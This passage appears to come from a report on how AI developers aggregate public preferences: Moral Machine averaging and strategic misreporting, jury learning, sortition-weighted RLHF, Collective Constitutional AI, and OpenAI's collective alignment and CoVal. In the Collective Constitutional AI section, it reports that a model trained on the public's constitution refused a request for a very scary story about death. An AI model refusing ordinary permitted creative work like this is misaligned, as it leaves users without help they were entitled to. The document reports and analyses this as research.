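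To find out how often that happens, assume that cases are spread evenly over directions, so that no mix of youth and lawfulness gaps is more common than another. Two arrows then disagree on a share of cases equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. The groups are 90° apart, so they disagree on half of all cases. The average lies 23.2° from the majority's arrow, so it goes against the majority in 23.2/180, or 12.9%, of all cases. The minority wins all of these, and 12.9% out of 50% is 25.8%. The formula in the extended version of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* gives the same result directly:

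minority's share of contested cases = angle from majority to average / angle from majority to minority = 23.2/90 = 25.8%

If the minority also wants to spare the old rather than the young, the angle between the two groups' arrows is wider. At 150°, the minority's arrow is (−0.87, 0.5) and the average is (0.44, 0.15), which is only 18.8° from the majority's arrow. The minority's share falls to 18.8/150, or 12.5%.

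| Angle between the groups | Contested share of all cases | Angle from majority to average | Minority's share of contested cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

These figures fit Feffer and colleagues' general result that an honest minority always wins less than its share of the population, and that the shortfall grows with the disagreement.

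This is because the car uses only the direction of the average, not its length. When the groups are directly opposed, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in the majority's direction. The preference is less than half as strong as before, but a car that weakly prefers to spare the young makes the same choices as one that strongly prefers it. The minority can change decisions only through the part of its arrow that points sideways, towards something the majority is indifferent about. At 90° the whole arrow points sideways, while at 150° the sideways part is only half the arrow's length, and the part that opposes the majority is outweighed.

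Averaging serves this minority better than the most familiar alternative, a majority vote on each case, which would leave it with nothing. The minority loses out only by the standard that a group's influence should be proportional to its size, which not everyone would apply to moral questions. If 30% of people wanted cars to spare the rich, few would think it fair to let them decide 30% of the contested crashes. The shortfall is also small when groups mostly agree, and the demographic groups in the Moral Machine data share the same preferences but hold them with different strength. But people in the same demographic group can still hold opposed moral views, and a survey of age or income wouldn't identify who is on each side.

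### What each group gains by lying

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone answers honestly. If people know that their answers will control real cars, they may get a result closer to what they want by misreporting their preferences. Feffer and colleagues analyse this as a game in which each group reports an arrow and wants the average to be as close as possible to its true arrow. All arrows have the same length, so a group can't gain influence by reporting a longer one, but it can report a different direction.

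If the majority is honest in the 90° example, the minority does best by reporting an arrow at 115°, pretending to want the young to die when it is indifferent to age. This moves the average from 23.2° to 25.4°, the furthest any report can move it, and raises the minority's share from 25.8% to 28.2%. A minority whose true arrow is at 150° also does best by reporting 115°, hiding some of its opposition. Its share rises from 12.5% to 16.9%.

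The majority can gain much more. If the minority honestly reports 90°, the majority can report an arrow turned 25.4° from its true one, away from the minority's, at (0.90, −0.43), pretending to favour people who cross illegally. On lawfulness, the majority then contributes 0.7 × −0.43 = −0.3, which cancels the minority's 0.3. Only youth remains, so the majority wins every contested case. Feffer and colleagues prove that a majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports.

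An equilibrium is a pair of reports from which neither group can gain by changing its own. The majority's false report and the minority's honest one form an equilibrium in this example, because any other report would leave the minority worse off. In every equilibrium of this kind the majority gets everything, since otherwise it would change its report. One exists only if the angle between the groups' true arrows is less than

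180° − arcsin(*α*/(1 − *α*))

where *α* is the minority's share of the population. For a 30% minority the limit is 154.6°, so at both 90° and 150° strategic reporting reduces the minority's share to zero.

Above the limit, the reports never settle. Suppose the minority's true arrow is at 170°. The majority can cancel a pull from one side, but the minority is almost directly opposite and gains from a pull in either direction. It switches sides, the majority adjusts, and the minority switches back, so the car's behaviour would depend on when the developer stopped collecting answers. The limit is lower when the groups are closer in size, at about 125° for a minority of 45%.

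These results probably have little bearing on the existing data. Visitors had no reason to think that their clicks would steer a car, and they judged dilemmas instead of reporting arrows, which makes precise misreporting harder. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members wouldn't need to coordinate if they knew the size of each group and the direction of the average. But one person among 1.3 million has almost no effect, so large-scale lying would probably take a campaign, though it could be as simple as a post telling people always to spare the jaywalker.

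The original method also has a weakness that the simplified model leaves out. Because the method doesn't fix the length of people's arrows, someone who answers very consistently gets larger weights, and so more influence on the average, than someone who hesitates between the options. A person who follows a crude rule could therefore outweigh one who thinks about each case.

### Other ways to share the decisions

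Taking the median respondent's weight on each feature, instead of the average, would remove an individual's incentive to lie. But the majority would then decide every contested case, even if everyone were honest, because when 70% of people hold the same weights, the median weights are the ones they hold.

A random draw, in which the developer uses the preferences of one respondent picked at random, does better on proportionality. The minority then has a 30% chance of deciding, however deep the disagreement is, and nobody gains by lying, since a false report could only hurt the person who made it. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have nevertheless called such methods unattractive because they leave too much to chance and ignore everyone except the person drawn. On the Moral Machine, that person might not have answered seriously.

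How often the draw is held also matters. With a single draw for all cars, the minority's preference decides either every crash or none. With a new draw for each crash, two identical crashes could kill different people, which relatives of the dead would find hard to accept.

A developer could also guarantee proportional shares without using chance, for example by keeping a tally and letting the minority decide three of every ten contested cases. Whether a pedestrian lives would then depend on whose turn it was. A group could also save its turns for major cases by pretending not to care about minor ones.

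The developer could also set the angle directly, placing the combined arrow 30% of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's, at 27° in the first example and 45° in the second. The minority then wins exactly 30% of contested cases, and the car treats identical crashes alike. Averaging would give the same result only if the developer raised the minority's weight from 0.30 to 0.34 at 90° and to 0.42 at 150°. The rule therefore gives people more weight for disagreeing more, which encourages them to exaggerate. If the majority were honest, a minority at 90° that claimed to be at 120° would win 40% of contested cases. The rule also fails when the groups are directly opposed, because the two ways round the circle are equally short and both lead to an arrow based partly on something neither group cares about.

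All of these rules require the developer to know what people prefer, and the tally and the angle rule also require knowing who belongs to which group. A chatbot has an easier task than a car because it can report the 70–30 split, and it needs such a rule only if it also recommends something.

### Who answered, and what they couldn't say

The Moral Machine's respondents selected themselves, which is the most obvious objection to the data. Awad and colleagues reply that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been nearly impossible for a survey this complex. They also point out that the results make sense. For example, the more a country's culture differs from that of the United States, the more its respondents' choices differ from those of Americans (a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries).

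This is good evidence that the answers aren't just noise, but it doesn't rule out a bias shared by the website's visitors in every country. If the respondents in every country were young men who like technology, the comparisons between countries could be sound while every country's figures were off in the same direction. The remark that the respondents resemble early buyers of driverless cars helps even less, because many of the people these cars might kill are pedestrians who will never own one.

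Averaging individuals also weights each country by how many people there happened to use the website. In the 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125, so the country with the most respondents has more than 4,400 times the influence of the country with the fewest.

Critics also object that the dilemmas are artificial. Visitors knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, whereas a real car would have only probabilities. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

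The Moral Machine also gave visitors no option to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how developers should program self-driving cars. When respondents had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so.

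Awad and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the wording favoured equality because the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

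The reply also included new data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors, who had set a slider for each of the nine preferences after judging their dilemmas. For sex, fitness and social status, the most common choice was the middle of the scale, which meant equal treatment, but most people still favoured the young. The choice of equal treatment clearly conflicted with visitors' earlier choices only on status, where they had favoured high-status characters. However, the sliders started at a position estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have nudged people towards confirming them.

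The two sides therefore roughly agree that cars should ignore sex, fitness and status, and disagree mainly about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, whereas the slider responses favored sparing children. If a chatbot reported either result as the public's view on this, its answer would partly reflect how researchers asked the question.

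Averaging makes the missing option a more serious problem. Suppose 90% of respondents give sex a weight of zero because they think the car should ignore it, and the other 10% put women one point above men. The average is then 0.1 in favour of women. Whenever two groups differed only in sex, the car would spare the women, although 90% of respondents wanted it to ignore sex. To avoid this, a developer would have to ask people which features the car may use before asking how much each one matters.

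### Where experts and the law come in

The averaging method gives no extra weight to people who know more, so an ethicist or road-safety engineer who visited the website counts as one voter in 1.3 million. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that visitors may be poorly informed or may not have thought for long, but reply that developers can choose other voters. Some of them helped to apply the method to a food charity in Pittsburgh, where a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff judged who should receive donations. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. This shows that the method can work with informed people, but these voters were informed about their own charity, and it is less clear who the equivalent group would be for crashes on public roads.

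Noothigattu and colleagues intend the car to use the average only when it can't avoid the dilemma by technical means and legal constraints don't settle it. Developers could add legal or ethical principles over time and fall back on public preference where those don't settle the choice. Under this design, the German commission's rule against distinctions by age would take priority, and the developer would have to remove age from the scores. The published system contains no such rules, and its features still include sex and profession. Noothigattu and colleagues call adding principles the most important next step.

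Awad and colleagues give a different reason for not leaving the matter to specialists. They argue that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave, their work would be useless if the public disagreed and refused to buy the cars or accept them on the roads. This is a good reason for a government to find out what people think before it writes the rules, and to prepare an explanation if it overrules them. It is a weaker reason for a chatbot to adopt the majority's view, since a user who asks whether the child should live may want to know what is right rather than what the public would accept.

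## Jury learning and the choice of whose judgments a model predicts

Noothigattu and colleagues gave every Moral Machine respondent the same weight, so the average depended on who happened to visit the website. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that predicts how each person in a dataset would judge a new case and makes the developer choose whose predicted judgments count.

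Jury learning was built for moderating online comments. Five people rated each of the 107,620 social media comments in its dataset for toxicity, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", raters disagree 35.9% of the time. A standard classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, learns a single label for each comment, often the majority's. About 74% of the people behind a typical label in this dataset are White, but people who use the classifier see only its verdicts.

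### One comment, two juries

Suppose a user writes a comment about driverless cars, "Old people who can't cross in time should stay at home," and asks a chatbot whether it is toxic. A developer could use jury learning to answer such questions.

The model predicts a person's rating from the text of the comment, the person's recorded characteristics (such as age, race and politics) and the ratings that person gave to other comments. Film recommendation systems work similarly, but they can usually use other viewers' ratings of the same film, whereas nobody has rated the new comment.

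The developer then describes who should fill each seat on a jury, which has twelve seats by default. The system draws 100 juries at random from the people who fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. It reports the median of these averages, so a few unusual juries have little effect on the verdict.

Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 1.8 from people over 65 and 0.8 from younger people. A jury with two older members, roughly their share of the US population, would typically give

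(2 × 1.8 + 10 × 0.8) / 12 = 0.97

This is just below 1, so the comment counts as not toxic. A jury of six older and six younger members would give 1.30, and the same comment would count as toxic.

The system also shows how close the decision was. People of the same age judge differently, so perhaps 45 of the 100 juries with two older members would average 1 or more. A developer can search for the smallest change in the seats that would reverse the verdict. Here, changing one seat is enough, since three older and nine younger members give an average of 1.05.

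Averaging gives more influence to people with strong views. If three jurors rate a comment 4 and nine rate it 0, the average is 1 and the comment counts as toxic, although three-quarters of the jury see nothing wrong with it. Under a majority vote, which the method also allows, the comment would not count as toxic.

Jury learning makes the weighting visible. Older people have a sixth of the seats on one jury and half on the other, and this changes the answer. But the developer can't tell from the ratings which jury they should use. Gordon and colleagues accept this and claim only that the procedure is fairer, not that its outcomes are. They warn that a developer who picked racist jurors would get a racist model. They want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try alternatives. Someone whose comment was removed could then object to the jury, though publication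 alone wouldn't oblige the organisation to change it.

### How well the model predicts its jurors

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on comments that were not in its training data. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for everyone. The improvement was largest for groups whose ratings the classifier had predicted poorly. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

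A test of whole juries used comments that ten people had rated and treated those ten as the jury. Across 550 such juries, jury learning's prediction of the average rating was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. With only ten raters, the average depends a lot on who they are, and only jury learning uses information about the raters.

The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. Compared with the raters behind the standard classifier, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of the classifications, and the changes tended to affect comments that the original raters had disagreed about. The comparison was with the standard classifier, not with jury learning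 on the original mix of raters, so some of the changes may have come from the new model rather than the new juries.

In 2022, Gordon and colleagues used BERTweet to read the comments. It is far smaller than current language models, so the advantage over a standard classifier might be different today. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a model that matches or beats jury learning on every dataset tested and trains about twice as fast.

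### Who should get the seats

A developer could give each group jury seats in proportion to its share of the population, or reserve extra seats for the people a comment affects or for experts. Suppose the experts in the example are professional moderators, and the model predicts they would rate the comment 0.5 on average.

| Rule for the seats | Jury | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
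| Population shares | 2 older, 10 younger | 0.97 | Not toxic |
| Four extra seats for those affected | 6 older, 6 younger | 1.30 | Toxic |
| Four seats for experts | 2 older, 6 younger, 4 moderators | 0.87 | Not toxic |

Allocating jury seats by population share gives every person equal weight, but the developer still has to choose the population, which could be a country, the platform's users or everyone who might read the comment. Small groups also get very little say, even on comments about them. A group that makes up 3% of the population would get about a third of a seat.

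Reserving extra jury seats for the people affected would correct this. Gordon and colleagues imagine a news-sharing site that reserves four of its twelve seats for the group an article concerns, so women get these seats when the article is about women's rights. Ten of the 16 moderators said they had given priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. Two arguments for doing so are that members of a group may notice insults that other people miss and that they suffer most of the harm. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a model that automates this by predicting which group a statement targets and then how that group's members would rate it.

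It is difficult to decide who is affected. If a comment criticises how a religious community treats women, both the community's leaders and the women who have left it could claim the extra seats. The commenter also has a stake, since the jury may silence them. Reserving seats for the targets of criticism could make it too easy for them to suppress it.

In Gordon and colleagues' example of expert seats, doctors disagree about an MRI scan, and a developer may want to give more weight to those with particular training. Later tests can often show which doctors were right, so the developer could base the weights on track record, as Cooke's method does. No such test can settle whether a comment is toxic. A moderator may know a site's rules better than its users do, which is a good reason to give her a seat if the question is whether a comment breaks those rules, but a much weaker reason if it is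 how hurtful the comment is.

### Demographic labels as stand-ins for opinion

Assigning jury seats by age or race makes sense only if these categories are related to people's opinions, and the relation seems to be weak. When Gordon and colleagues gave their model only the raters' demographic groups and not their identities, its average error in predicting an individual's judgment rose from 0.61 to 0.81, not much better than the standard classifier's 0.90.

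Even some of that small gain may have little to do with demographics. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a Llama model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who had judged texts for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. Adding each person's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but made almost no difference for new people. The improvement was mainly for raters with a unique combination of characteristics, which identified them individually. If the data include only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the model can learn how she rates texts without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

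Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how raters' socio-demographic characteristics relate to their judgments in three datasets. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text. Agreement rates for pairs of raters from the same group and pairs from different groups differed by at most 3.1 percentage points.

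But Wang and colleagues also show why such small differences can matter. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another find a text offensive. Knowing someone's group hardly helps to predict her answer. But among 1,000 people from each group, about 600 and 500 would object, and a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. In their tests, considering the raters' characteristics left language models' accuracy at predicting individuals almost unchanged, at 58.8% instead of 58.7%, but reduced their mean squared error in predicting the whole population's opinion from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of this gain came from better estimates of how people in general would react, rather than from knowledge about particular groups.

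This is a reasonable defence of using demographics to estimate what large groups think, but it doesn't show that any one member represents the group well. Jury learning reduces this problem by predicting each juror's judgment separately, so two older jurors can disagree, and by drawing many juries. It also shows the developer where each juror stands within their group. A developer could rely less on demographics by choosing jurors for their politics or for how important religion is to them, both of which the dataset records.

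Raters' demographic labels can also be wrong. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports that some raters in what appears to be the same toxicity data gave conflicting information about themselves, such as two different age groups. Some of these conflicts may reflect real changes, because the data collection lasted several months.

### Choosing the raters who train a chatbot

Developers face the same choice when they train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried sortition, the selection by lot used for citizens' assemblies. They drew a panel of 145 from 1,394 people from several countries who had rated chatbot answers for an existing dataset. They set quotas so that the panel roughly matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. Within those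 quotas, their lottery gives the people least likely to be picked the highest possible chance of selection.

One model, the Hard Panel, learned only from the 145 panelists. Another, the Soft Panel, learned from everyone but weighted people by their chance of selection, so someone with a 20% chance counted four times as much as someone with a 5% chance. Sana and colleagues used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and had GPT-5.2 rank their answers to 3,000 questions, using 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. At the largest size, the Hard Panel beat a model trained on all the ratings without weights in 61.8% of comparisons, and the Soft Panel beat it in 52.0%.

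The Soft Panel's small advantage is probably a better estimate of the effect of representativeness than the Hard Panel's larger one. The two methods have the same training objective when averaged over all the panels that the lottery could draw, so much of the Hard Panel's extra success may have another cause. One possible cause is repetition. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the Hard Panel model trained on its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the unweighted model trained on its 57,750 only twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the Hard Panel model for fewer steps and it still came first, but that was still about 12 passes through its data. A model trained on 145 people drawn at random, without quotas, would be a fairer comparison.

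Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, so a British rater could fill a seat meant to represent Americans of the same age and religion. The quotas also apply to one characteristic at a time, so a panel could include the right number of women and the right number of Black people but no Black women. Sana and colleagues call quotas "imperfect proxies for values".

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of training models on different groups' feedback. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The researchers then trained separate versions of seven models on equal amounts of feedback from women or men,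 liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants.

Women's feedback led to less toxic answers than men's. Answers were more emotionally aware with feedback from liberals than from conservatives, and with feedback from White participants than from Black participants. The differences were three to five percentage points. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, so the results show that the choice of raters changes a model, but they don't show whose feedback is better. Black participants had found the original answers more emotionally aware than White participants did, and they might also disagree with GPT-4o-mini about the new ones.

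How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed on 85% of the answers. Training on every rating separately reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the original model, while training on the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158. Training only on unanimous ratings reduced it by 0.039, though this left about 260 of the 1,761 answers to learn from.

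Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but averaging the ratings of each answer worked almost as well as keeping them all (0.229), even though an average doesn't show who disagreed. The benefit may come from keeping information about how toxic an answer is, which a majority vote can discard. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents minorities better, since it could become more polite without reflecting their views.

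Weights can also improve predictions for reasons unrelated to fairness. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict how people in 131 countries would answer survey questions. Their method divides a country into demographic groups, generates several viewpoints within each group, predicts an answer from each viewpoint and combines the results. They tested it on 28,763 country-question pairs by measuring the distance between predicted and real opinion, where zero is a perfect match. Across four models, the distance was between 0.275 and 0.288 when groups were weighted by population share, and between 0.267 and 0.287 when they were weighted equally. Giving small groups more weight than large ones worked about as well as equal weights.

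Weighting groups equally can predict a national survey result better than weighting them by population, even though larger groups contribute more to the actual result. Wu and colleagues found that the model's predictions tended to be worse for larger groups. Suppose 80% of a country belongs to a group in which 60% support a policy, and 90% of everyone else supports it, so national support is 66%. If a model wrongly predicts 40% for the large group but is right about the small one, weighting by population gives 50% and equal weighting gives 65%. Equal weighting comes closer only because it gives the bad prediction less weight. Wu and colleagues warn that equal weighting is not a universal fairness rule, and that their predictions should not replace surveys or consultation with the communities affected.

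### Predicted jurors and consulted ones

The jurors in jury learning don't judge the case themselves either. Most of the raters in Gordon and colleagues' data scored about 20 comments, and the system predicts how they would score comments they have never read. They can't object to a prediction of their opinion or change their minds after hearing from another juror. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI agents that people can inspect and correct, makes a similar criticism of simulated people in general.

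*The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) argues that replacing human participants with language models conflicts with the values of representation and inclusion. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that members of a simulated community should help design the simulation and interpret its results, rather than only review the finished product. It also says that if the output conflicts with what members report about their own lives, the developers should treat this as a failure of the model.

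In practice, nobody can assemble twelve people for every comment on a large platform, and a standard classifier doesn't consult anyone about new comments either. This is a good argument for preferring jury learning to the classifier, but a developer still isn't entitled to claim that older people have approved a decision when a model has only predicted that they would. The predictions can also be wrong. Taking the median protects against errors about a few jurors, but not against errors about most of a group. Gordon and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the error for each group separately and involving the people concerned in checking the models.

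Developers can also use predictions to decide when to ask real people. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built for Reddit that predicts how each member of a moderation team would judge a post. If it predicts disagreement, it recommends that several moderators vote on the post instead of leaving the decision to one. In a simulation with toxicity ratings, sending a third of the cases to panels made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. In a more realistic test, where crowdworkers applied an actual Reddit rule, 60% of the cases had to go to panels to achieve this.

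A chatbot can't assemble a panel while a user waits for an answer, but it could tell the user that the comment about older pedestrians would probably divide readers by age. Its developer could also ask real people the most divisive questions before training the next version.

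## Public input to the rules AI developers write for their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked people how a model should behave in general, rather than predicting their answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on principles for a chatbot. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec.

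### How votes became a constitution

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model using a written list of principles called a constitution. The model judges which of two answers better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive," and learns to give answers like the ones it preferred. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) used the same method with principles drawn from the public.

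The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, which the survey company couldn't track. Participants also had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter received more spam. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter excluded many people whom chatbots might still affect.

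Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that can't be met through a constitution, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

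Polis groups participants by how they vote, without using their demographics. It found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 or more to be kept. If 95% of the larger group and 75% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.71 and fails, even though about 88% of all participants support it. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and passes. The formula gives both groups equal weight whatever their size, so the smaller one can keep out a statement it dislikes.

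*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the process points towards more democratic AI, but calls it a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because a majority can't overrule the smaller group. However, the formula gives little protection to a minority too small to form its own group. If 5% of participants object to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement still passes easily, scoring 0.90 if the objectors are spread evenly across the groups and 0.86 if they are all in the smaller one.

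The researchers chose the cut-off to make the public constitution comparable to Anthropic's existing one, not to set how much agreement a principle ought to have. The existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They then merged overlapping statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, ten statements about bias and objectivity became four. The final constitution has 75 principles, and the researchers gave no extra weight to those that mattered more to people.

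### What the agreement rule left out

Some of the rejected statements were odd, such as the suggestion that the AI should be an ordained minister. The rule also rejected both sides of a real disagreement. One statement put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and another put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution has no principle on this choice. GenEth leaves a similar gap on contested questions.

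Huang and colleagues found that participants agreed on most statements, and they suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. The evidence for this is weak, because hardly anyone would vote against a chatbot being honest or respectful, and people who agree on such principles may disagree about how to apply them, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

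Vague principles cause a related problem because they leave value judgments to the model. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, single out "Choose the response that has the most good qualities," one of the public's 75 principles. The public approved this wording, but a model that applies it has to decide which qualities are good.

### How the trained model differed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, a list of 58 principles that predates the 2026 document described earlier. Training was otherwise the same. The two models did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, and the difference was particularly large for disability. This fits the public's constitution, under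 which answers should be accessible to people with disabilities.

Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, they slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's principles, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

Public input did not make the model's opinions more like the public's. On questions from US opinion surveys, its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. People may want a chatbot to be impartial even though they have opinions, so a chatbot trained on their rules can differ from one trained to predict their answers.

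Participants voted on general statements without seeing how a model might apply them, so some effects would have been hard to foresee. The public's constitution favours the response that is "least scary," and the model trained on it refused when the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, while the other model wrote one. Many participants who approved this principle would probably have wanted an exception for people who ask to be scared.

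These examples suggest that a constitution affects behaviour, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed it. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle.

### Comparing the public with the Model Spec

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI avoided the problem of abstract principles by asking participants to rank four concrete answers to each prompt and explain their choices. Three of the answers reflected different views of what a good response would be, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English, but they could write their explanations in their own language.

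The participants never reviewed the Model Spec. To compare their preferences with it, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranks the same four answers according to the document. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

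The 80% agreement figure is weaker evidence of public support than it seems. The Model Spec is open to interpretation, so another ranker might have ranked the answers differently. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model that did the ranking. That model may agree with people partly because it has learned what they like, regardless of what the Model Spec says. Researchers could test this by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec and measuring how far agreement falls.

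OpenAI looked for changes to the document in two ways. In one, a reasoning model analysed the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against people's written explanations. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the explanations of a much larger group. OpenAI used both methods to look for preferences that participants shared, and left the disagreements among them to future research.

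### Which changes OpenAI accepted

The proposals then went through internal review. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), which reproduces some of the wording, one adopted change concerned political persuasion. The old text allowed general persuasive political content, provided it didn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, and adds that the topic, politician or party makes no difference. So a user can ask for a persuasive speech supporting a named candidate if it is meant for the general public.

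OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, and the company refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle, but said it needed more research and product work to offer this responsibly.

OpenAI had said that the more authority a rule had, the less likely it was to change. In Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the February 2025 version, the rule against targeted political manipulation has the highest level of authority, and neither businesses nor users can override it. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also prohibit individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them first.

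OpenAI has final authority over the Model Spec. In March 2026, it explained that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a group from several departments approves the final text. In the same account, OpenAI described collective alignment as a continuing investment but didn't announce another round of public proposals. The main follow-up has been CoVal, a dataset that OpenAI published in January 2026. It included a new survey, which tested the dataset and did not ask people to approve changes to the Model Spec.

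### CoVal and the weight of one person's criterion

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used more of the data from the 2025 study to examine why people prefer one answer to another. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants had rated six criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. Removing unusable entries left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

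An answer earns points for each criterion it satisfies:

points = mean rating × (number of raters)^¼

The researchers add up the points an answer earns and divide by the highest possible total. Suppose a user asks whether the law should require the energy-saving mode, and there are two criteria. Sixteen people rate "present both sides," with a mean of 6. One person writes "recommend the rule" and rates it 10. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the first criterion is worth 6 × 2 = 12 points and the second is worth 10 × 1 = 10. An answer that only presents both sides scores 12/22, or 0.55, and one that only recommends the rule scores 0.45.

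| Rule for the points | Present both sides (16 raters) | Recommend the rule (1 rater) | Share of points for presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating alone | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| CoVal | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Sum of all ratings | 96 | 10 | 91% |

CoVal's rule is a compromise between ignoring the number of raters and weighting each criterion in proportion to it. A criterion needs sixteen times as many raters to get twice the weight.

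The rule gives a lot of influence to people who write their own criteria, because nobody else rates those criteria. Someone who writes a criterion probably cares about it and will rate it highly. If everyone saw the same six ready-made criteria, more than half of the 15 or so criteria for an average prompt would come from one person each. Nine of these, each rated 10, would be worth 90 points, against 72 for six shared criteria with 16 raters and a mean rating of 6. Showing people one another's criteria, as Polis does, would reveal how much support each one has.

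A mean rating, like a pooled probability, can hide disagreement. Ratings of 8 and −8 average to zero, so a criterion that divides people evenly can end up with no weight.

### What the core set drops

OpenAI released the criteria in two forms. The full set keeps criteria that contradict one another. For example, on whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion calls for arguments on both sides, while another calls for a clear stance instead of a balanced summary.

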